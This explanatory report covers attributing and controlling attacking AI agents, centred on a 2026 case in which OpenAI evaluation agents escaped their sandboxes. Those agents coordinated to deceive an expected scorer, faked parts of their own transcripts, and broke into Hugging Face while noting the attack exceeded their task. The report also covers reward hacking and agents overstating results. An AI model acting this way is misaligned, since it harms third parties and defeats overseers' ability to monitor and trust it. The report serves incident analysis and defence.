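# Attribution and control of autonomous AI agents that attack across networks

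## What are attacking AI agents, and what do attribution and control mean?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Most agents write software, handle office work or browse the web. Some break into computer systems, either because a person ordered it or because breaking in brought them closer to a goal that nobody meant them to pursue that way. Attribution means establishing which machine and which AI model carried out such an attack, who started the agent and on whose behalf, and how certain each answer is. Control is the power to direct, confine and stop an agent. Different parties may hold each of these powers.

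In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations. The company judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was using agents in this way. Anthropic can observe only the use of its own models, so these findings do not cover attacks run on other models.

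### The parts of an agent

A model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness passes the model a goal and a description of the situation, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command and feeds the result back. The model then picks the next action, and the loop repeats.

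NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same two parts to define an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026): at least one generative model and "scaffolding", another word for the harness, which equips the model to take "discretionary actions". Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 30 widely used agents, applies four criteria instead of choosing among the existing definitions. An agent must work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls unaided), change something outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions.

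The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells or grants access to it. The operator may be acting for a state or group, called the sponsor. Products often involve more companies than these. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, although other firms had built many of the products. HubSpot, for example, sells agents that business customers configure themselves, so it cannot foresee every use, and its customers have no way to inspect the underlying model. An operator can also run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines, and then no provider sees what the model is doing.

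Automated attacks are much older than agents. A script runs the same commands in the same order every time. A worm, such as the Morris worm of 1988, copies itself from machine to machine using methods its author wrote into it, and it can't spread further where those methods fail. When a command fails, an agent reads the error message and tries something else. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, agents checked whether security products were detecting the group's malicious software. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the software until the detection stopped. Defenders who have analyzed a worm know more or less everything it can do. They learn much less from the files of an agent's harness, because the model decides what to do during the attack.

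That flexibility comes with lower reliability. During the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Security specialists share a vocabulary for the stages of an intrusion. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists 14 stages, and CyberArk, a security company, describes each as something the attacker is trying to do. Knowing about six of them is enough to follow most cases.

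The attacker first looks for weaknesses by finding out which of the target's computers can be reached from the internet and what software they run (reconnaissance). The attacker then gets in through a flaw in that software or with a stolen password (initial access). Once inside, the attacker collects credentials, which are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. The attacker uses these to get into other machines (lateral movement), which is hard to spot because a login with a stolen password looks much like any other. Then the attacker gathers valuable data and copies it out (exfiltration). Through most of this, the attacker also needs a channel for sending orders to compromised machines and receiving results (command and control).

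A ransomware case shows how agents run through these stages. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a break-in that began at a publicly reachable interface of a company's software. One agent mapped the internal network. Others searched the company's code for passwords, which the attacker used to reach the store of administrators' credentials. The whole attack took less than 10 hours, while Unit 42 would expect human teams to need about two weeks. It used more than 50 catalogued techniques and did not depend on any previously unknown flaw. Part of this account comes from what the attacker said during the ransom negotiations, but investigators also found traces of agents at work, such as structured notes that agents had passed to one another.

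People still took part in both cases, but did much less. In one sequence from the 2025 campaign, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. Extracting a database took the agent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

Agents also complicate command and control. The harness needs a channel to the compromised machines and, unless the model runs on the same computer, a connection to the model. In the ransomware case, the attacker used stolen keys to run the victim's own cloud AI service. This could hide the agents' traffic among the victim's normal AI use, and the victim paid for the computing.

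### Four questions of attribution

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates attribution to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. When an AI agent attacks, nobody presses the keys for most of the attack, so the second question becomes two questions, which model chose the actions and which operator started it. Attribution then has to identify the machine, the model, the operator, and the sponsor, meaning the party ultimately responsible.

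An invented case shows how an investigator can answer one of these questions and not the next. A freight company in Antwerp discovers that someone copied its customer records overnight. Its logs show connections from a rented server in Finland. The hosting company there confirms the address and preserves the disk, so the investigator has identified the machine. The disk holds the files of a harness, including a record of its calls to a commercial AI model and the access key it used. The model's provider looks up the key and confirms which of its models answered. But the account belongs to a dental software firm in Ohio, whose key was stolen a month earlier. Whoever rented the server paid with a stolen card, so the investigator can't trace the operator any further.

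The investigator still has a hint about the sponsor, because the agent's instructions on the disk were to look for shipments to one particular army. A hostile state would want that information, but so would a criminal hoping to sell it. A third party could also have written the instructions as a false flag, which is evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work. The investigator can therefore be certain about the machine and the model, but knows nothing about the operator and can only guess at the sponsor.

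The stolen key in this story resembles a real case. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account they used was in a victim's name.

Investigators can also identify an attack's sponsor before its operators, whom they may know only by online aliases. Lin describes a long espionage campaign that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2013. Mandiant attributed the campaign with high confidence to a particular unit of the Chinese army, based on evidence such as the unit's location, its recruitment and the industries the hackers had stolen from. It was far less sure of the hackers' real names.

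*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers military AI, similarly separates the questions of which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It does not treat a finding on one as proof of another.

How far an investigation must go depends on its purpose. A company that wants the attack to stop may need to identify only the machine. A prosecutor needs to identify a person, and a government considering sanctions against another state needs to identify the sponsor. Different parties hold the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim typically sees what the agent did, while the provider has detailed logs tied to an account, and neither can efficiently match the two. The paper acknowledges that human hackers cause the same difficulty, but argues that the problem is urgent with agents because they act quickly and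 because no operator may have intended the harm.

### Directing, confining and halting

Directing an agent means setting its goal and changing its course. Confining it means limiting what it can reach, and halting it means making it stop. Five parties can each hold some share of these powers.

| Party | Directing | Confining | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sets the goal, the instructions and the points where a person must approve | Chooses the agent's tools, permissions and network access | Shuts down the harness |
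| Provider | Trains the model to refuse some requests | Restricts what an account may do | Blocks the account or the key |
| Hosting company | None | Restricts the server's connections | Switches off the server |
| Victim | None | Limits what each credential opens, isolates machines | Shuts the agent out of its own network only |
| State | Commands its own operators | Sets legal limits on operators and providers | Orders companies in its territory to cut off service |

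The operator's power to direct an agent depends partly on the model's provider. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, and the 2025 attackers got it to cooperate only by posing as security testers. They then steered it by approving a few key steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and using stolen credentials.

Confinement usually means a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that control which code a model can run and whether its actions reach the outside world. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of their 30 agents, though companies may isolate agents without saying so publicly. Victims can also confine an intruding agent. In the ransomware case, the attacker tried to plant hidden access in the files that configure the company's cloud systems,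 but the company's rules on who may change those files stopped it.

Of the same 30 agents, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way, although they run without supervision. Some business platforms offer only a switch that stops every agent at once. Providers can act without the operator's help. In 2025, Anthropic spent ten days banning the attackers' accounts as it found them.

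Stopping an agent takes less knowledge than attributing it. In the Antwerp case, the Finnish hosting company can switch off the server and the provider can cancel the stolen key before anyone learns who the operator is. But the operator still has the harness and can start again with another server and key. If the agent had run on an open-weight model, there would have been no key to cancel.

Loss of control means that an agent keeps acting against its operator's wishes and the operator cannot promptly stop it. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article on state use of such agents, gives three causes: design flaws let the agent drift from its objective, an adversary subverts it, or several agents interact in ways nobody foresaw. The article notes that states have so far been able to "pause, redirect, or abort" their cyber operations, and gives this as one reason serious escalation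 has been rare. An operator who could stop an agent but has not noticed what it is doing has not lost control in this sense, although the damage may be the same.

### Obeying, exceeding and hijacked

An agent may break into a system because an attacker directed it to, as in the 2025 campaign and the ransomware case. The operator is then the culprit or works for the culprit, and has every reason to hide. An agent may also break in because it exceeds its task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. In such cases the operator is an identifiable company that may not know about the attack, and there is no sponsor to find because nobody wanted the attack.

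In the remaining situation, an outsider hijacks someone else's agent. Agents read web pages, emails and files, and a model can mistake text planted there for an instruction. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they studied, and Anthropic lists such attacks on other people's agents as something opportunistic criminals do. The provider's logs will then lead to an operator who is also a victim, while the person who planted the text may have no account with the provider.

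NIST makes roughly the same distinctions. In its request for information, it separates outside attacks on a model, including hidden triggers planted in it earlier, from harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. It leaves the deliberate use of agents for cyberattacks to other guidance.

Some cases come close to hijacking an agent. The attackers of 2025 deceived Claude about their purpose, but they were its operators, so the agent was obeying them and no outsider had hijacked it. The thieves who used a company's access key for three weeks took over an account and ran their own work through it. It would have been a hijacking if they had planted text that turned the company's own agent against its network, and the harness, credentials and logs would then all have belonged to the company.

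## What happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and how were they identified?

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the most fully documented case of agents exceeding their task. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI had the evidence in its own systems but did not recognise it until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and three outside researchers have examined most of the agents' transcripts.

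### A message board for agents

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Agents attempted many tasks, and training reinforced whatever behaviour scored well. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and for many tasks it had no internet access and no approved way to contact other agents. It could, however, install software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its internal network. Agents shared one login for the store, which could reach the internet to fetch packages.

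On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent reasoned that some other agent might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. By the next day other agents had found such notes and were leaving their own, which their shared login already allowed them to do. On 26 May agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet through it, partly with information from the notes. The same day, other agents used leaked user credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack.

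When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack, it found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and earned a reward for it. During one of the training runs for the model that later led the attack, agents probed their surroundings for such flaws more and more often. They also began to give each other data they were not supposed to share.

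The July evaluations used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, which proves that the attack worked. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block hacking and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. Of the tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent are impossible, because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the string.

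From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It had just rebuilt Artifactory after an outage, which erased the earlier notes. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help by creating a directory in the store with the request as its name. Other agents noticed and replied in the same way.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed there were among the 198 that its models had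 never solved.

Within hours the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its secret strings, which gave them the answer to every task. But the published ExploitGym paper describes a second check, on whether the agent used the intended flaw. In their reasoning traces, agents wrote that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the string, so nothing the agents did after working out the strings could improve their scores.

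Hundreds of agents worked on deceiving the scorer they expected to evaluate them. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify their own transcripts or find out how the scorer worked. One agent with an unusually large budget gave out about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents set up mailboxes and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results might help the others. Coordination still often broke down. For example, one agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

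### The break-in

On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. It gave them a convenient connection to the internet, and they launched the rest of the attack from it. The next morning an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board.

The break-in began early on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset designed so that Hugging Face's servers disclosed their own secrets when they processed it. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers, and in under 13 hours the agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 production servers (servers that handle real users' requests). The agents also copied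 four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system.

About 700 agents took part. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Roughly 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents ran their command and control through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform, which hid where the agents were. The compromised servers fetched their orders from the dataset and uploaded the results there, and the agents read the results from outside. The servers did not connect to OpenAI or to the launchpad.

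Agents remarked many times in their reasoning traces that the attack went beyond the assigned task. One agent noted this and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined. A few held back from particular steps. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people), although both were working from a hijacked machine at the time. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did so.

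Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and contacted Modal to have them removed from the launchpad. Some of these agents wrote in their traces that the service must be overloaded, and waited for it to recover.

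The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed. All five appear to hold tasks or solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym, a closely related benchmark. The agents also altered a private code repository and submitted a proposed change with a harmless-sounding description, but the change never reached the company's products.

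### What Hugging Face could tell on its own

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through a system that uses AI models to separate security warnings from everyday noise. It then tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused. The attack commands in the logs triggered their safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and completed in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

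Hugging Face had unusually good evidence because, while driving the agents out, it recovered some of their logs from the launchpad and could compare them with its own server records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. These include two days of preparation on the launchpad, before the servers revealed anything. The pace was uneven, with 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 the next day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but an agent can try another path almost immediately.

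Even with both sets of logs, Hugging Face could not identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack from start to finish. The harness looked like one made for security research. The company did not know which model the system used, but considered that it might be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model without safeguards. It did not mention the possibility that the system had escaped from an AI company's own test. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement.

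On the four questions of attribution, Hugging Face had identified a machine, the launchpad, and had a fair idea of the kind of harness, but it had not identified the model or the operator. It also could not tell how many agents were involved. Its later timeline describes a single agent throughout, while the transcripts show about 700.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, when it asked as a customer whether the intruder had affected its data.

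At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts and permissions. The agents responsible belonged to a later evaluation run and used a different research model. They had found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but at that point nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

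OpenAI linked its investigation to Hugging Face's through a user account on a platform for storing software files, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The account's login details had leaked onto a public website, and agents had been using it to store tools and stolen data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files there and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after a break-in to its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this answer as the moment OpenAI realised that the two investigations concerned the same incident.

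Two more matches followed. Hugging Face had come across the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and made this public on 21 July.

Before OpenAI produced its own list, the credentials showed Hugging Face what the intruder had taken but didn't identify the intruder. Even the match left some doubt, since many Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the internet, where anyone could have found them. OpenAI says only that the match made it possible that both companies were looking at the same incident.

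The Organization 1 account would have led Hugging Face to another victim. To trace the attack further, Hugging Face would have needed the platform's login records, which might have shown only another machine that the agents were using as a relay.

The hostname is the one remaining clue that Hugging Face might have interpreted alone, but OpenAI's report does not give it. Hugging Face could have connected the hostname to OpenAI if it contained the company's name, but not if it was a generic internal name. Even a clear hostname would not have proved that OpenAI was responsible, because an outsider could have attacked from a compromised OpenAI server or planted the hostname to frame the company. Only OpenAI's logs could rule out these possibilities.

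Wijk and colleagues also found that on 10 July Hugging Face's defences had rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so Hugging Face had reason to expect traffic from it. The stolen datasets suggested that an agent was trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Hugging Face gives that explanation in its timeline, which it published in late July, after OpenAI had come forward. Before then, the same evidence would have fitted any company or research group running the benchmark.

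The identification therefore depended a good deal on chance, because the alert that started it concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have continued for some time to see itself as a possible victim. The identification also depended on OpenAI's willingness to come forward, and for five days nobody could say publicly that a foreign government was not involved. The security expert Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

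Investigators who took the trail at face value could also have implicated people who had nothing to do with the attack. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the maintainers of ExploitGym took no part in running OpenAI's evaluation, and their infrastructure was not involved. The launchpad ran on Modal's cloud, but the agents had broken into one customer's application there, and Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure. OpenAI found no sign that the agents harmed Organization 1 beyond misusing one user's account.

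### The alerts that came earlier

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw the notes in Artifactory and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool reported that something inside the research network was scanning for open connections. Responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other systems. This diagnosis, made two weeks before the break-in, was essentially right, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The agents already had administrator access to Artifactory by then and kept it for another week.

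The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought Artifactory down. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a serious compromise. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness that had given the agents administrator access and reported it to Artifactory's developer. Then they rebuilt the store, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

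OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. A large number of agents had caused the compromise while looking for ways out of their sandboxes and sharing what they found. The leaders repaired the compromised software, but this left the agents free to start again. Different people at OpenAI had seen the relevant facts in May and June, but those facts had not reached the people who decided whether to resume.

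These alerts came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not have identified the attacker, but they might have prevented the attack. They might also have helped OpenAI to recognise its own agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face described a swarm of agents with a harness for security research. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring never warned the researchers running the evaluation while the attack was under way. OpenAI says that the monitoring of reasoning traces it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

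### Shutting the agents down

Stopping the agents took OpenAI much longer than identifying them, although it owned the models and rented or ran all the machines the agents were meant to be on. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They then blocked the evaluation from running and cut off outgoing network connections from the sandboxes.

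By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down, and OpenAI locked away the model files. On 25 July, it stopped all remaining training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic, and shut that down too.

Training produces many saved versions of a model, and an organisation can copy each one to several places for different experiments. To be sure that a model has stopped, the organisation needs a complete list of the copies. OpenAI did not have one on 23 July, and the last version was found ten days after the first alert. OpenAI has since been building tools that can halt evaluations across the company.

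Material the agents left behind caused further problems. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped by 13 July, but their signing key was still in the store six days later, when agents running on another model obtained it. OpenAI rebuilt the affected group of servers and removed Artifactory from its sandbox environment.

### The outside review

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They were unpaid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with complete reasoning traces, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

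On their first visit, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them and found that the set lacked transcripts from most of those agents. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the set covered about 30 percent of the attack's messages. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, many of them new. The reviewers could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the board's activity.

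The reviewers discovered only on their third visit, with the larger set of transcripts, that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of them. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, contain faked results, meaning output that the displayed command did not produce. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". Every case they found was a small and obvious test. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases that they found in other ways, and a careful forgery would be harder to spot. However, the agents had to prepare each fake with actions that appeared in the transcript, and they did not try to disguise their reasoning traces.

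OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be true if the graders and monitors see a different record, though neither report says that they do.

The review also revised Hugging Face's account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had the agents' commands but not their reasoning, and had inferred that they wanted the answers to the benchmark. But by the time of the break-in, the agents already knew how to generate any answer they wanted. The reviewers examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, the program they hoped to fool, while 89 had also mentioned solutions or other agents' past attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent, and finding solutions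 or past attempts was the main motive for roughly 30 percent. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the agents and the reviewers had no time to check its work closely. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful for the group.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues report that the model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The reviewers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

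The most serious objection to the review is its narrow scope. OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. By agreement, the reviewers also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or the quality of its investigation and repairs. METR had published its own list of what an inquiry into such an incident should cover, and the review omitted three items on it: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

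As a result, the review provides strong independent evidence about what the agents did during one week, but almost none about how OpenAI handled them. The accounts of the missed alerts and the shutdown come from OpenAI alone. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the reviewers' report, although they state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their findings.

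Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw. Other researchers can't test how much the wording mattered, and they have no access to the model that led the attack.

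## How does tracing an attack differ when the attacker is an AI agent?

OpenAI recognised its own agents and told the victim. People who send agents to break into networks do not come forward, so investigators must rely on the evidence the attack leaves. They developed their methods on human hackers, who sleep at night, write in particular languages and reuse their tools. Using an agent weakens many of these clues, but it also produces records that a human hacker does not, such as a provider's log of every request. How well investigators can trace an agent depends largely on whether they can get those records.

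### How analysts identify human hackers

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty. Investigators ask technical questions about how the intruder got in and what happened on the machines, operational questions about the wider campaign and the kind of attacker who could have run it, and strategic questions about who was responsible and why. They can often settle technical questions from logs, but they can only infer a motive, so certainty tends to fall from technical to operational to strategic questions.

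Many clues to who carried out an attack come from the attackers' daily routines. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking in 2014, prosecutors noted that the officers' command-and-control systems operated only during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime. The security company CrowdStrike placed another group in Russia because it had built its software mostly during Russian working hours.

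Language can reveal where attackers come from. Careto, a spying program that the security company Kaspersky described in 2014, was controlled through servers in countries including Malaysia and Austria. But its developers had worked on computers with Spanish settings and used Spanish slang, for example in the name of an encryption key. Kaspersky's researchers thought non-native speakers were unlikely to have chosen such words.

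Reused tools connect one attack to another. Analysts were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote Duqu, because the two programs shared important components that few people had. Code that many hackers use is much weaker evidence. Attackers also reuse servers to save money and effort, and if they rent one, the hosting company has registration records and logs.

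Mistakes can expose a person directly. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to turn on an anonymising service before logging in to a chat system that the FBI had compromised, which revealed his internet address. A CrowdStrike researcher used registration records to trace a hacker's alias to a real person, whose online photo album included pictures of an office. Details in those pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan consider such links valuable because hackers wear no uniforms, and an individual may be the only visible connection between an attack and an organisation.

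Investigators can rarely learn an attacker's motive from the attacked machines, so the best attributions also draw on other sources. Moonlight Maze was a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other American institutions in the late 1990s. Investigators combined the computer evidence with intercepted communications, human intelligence and overhead images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. They could then attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies have far less access to such sources than states with large intelligence services.

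### What an agent does to each clue

A victim can learn little about the attackers' working hours from the timing of an attack, because an agent can run all night. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, whose agents kept gathering documents and searching for software flaws while their owners were away. But people still write the instructions and often approve important steps, probably during their own waking hours. The provider's logs and the harness record when they do this, but the victim can't see those records.

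Victims can also infer less about an attacker from the language used in an attack. CyberStrikeAI, a publicly available harness for security testing, generated forms and fake login pages in Japanese for attacks on Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Kaspersky's inference from slang about who wrote Careto would be weaker today, because models can write slang too. The language an operator uses to instruct the agent is more informative, but only someone who obtains the prompts or configuration files can see it.

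When a model writes the code, the programmer's own habits largely disappear from it. In 2026 Google's researchers examined a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown flaw and concluded that a model had helped to write it. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) lists the signs: explanatory comments like those in teaching material, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These features did not show who had asked for the program or which model was used, although Google did not believe that its own Gemini was involved.

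Tools have become a weaker clue because so many attackers use the same ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns that attackers are using ARTEX and similar harnesses, which automate the work of security testers. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google has found two others, CAIRN and PentAGI, in attacks on an American aerospace organisation and on organisations across Asia. Anyone can download PentAGI, so finding it on a server barely narrows the list of suspects. The tools operators add themselves are more distinctive. For example, a French-speaking activist whom Anthropic investigated in 2026 had written their own scanner and a search platform for exposing people's private details.

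The skill behind an attack used to narrow the suspects considerably. Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and access to the same type of centrifuge for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal, because it has seen a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator run campaigns that would have needed many specialists a year earlier. It also reviewed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous attackers stood out by how they organised their agents rather than by technical skill. An attack that needs rare equipment or inside information would still have few possible sponsors, since an AI model supplies neither.

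Agents need servers, domain names and network connections just as human hackers do, and these leave the same kinds of traces. But agents make it easier to replace this infrastructure than to reuse it, and each new server removes a possible link to an earlier attack. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 had agents register domains and set up the servers for its phishing emails, and it distributed its malicious software from disposable servers.

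The choice of targets remains one of the better clues to a sponsor, provided that the operator made the choice. The Russian group pursued Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, which fits the interests of the Russian state. Unit 42 describes a less clear case, in which an operator known as knaithe and KnYuan tried to break into more than 460 systems. In one session, the operator's agent itself chose which software to attack, based on how serious the known flaws were and how many systems were exposed. The agent's campaigns targeted systems in China indiscriminately. The operator also attacked a Malaysian government body by hand over several days, and that target reveals more about what the operator wanted.

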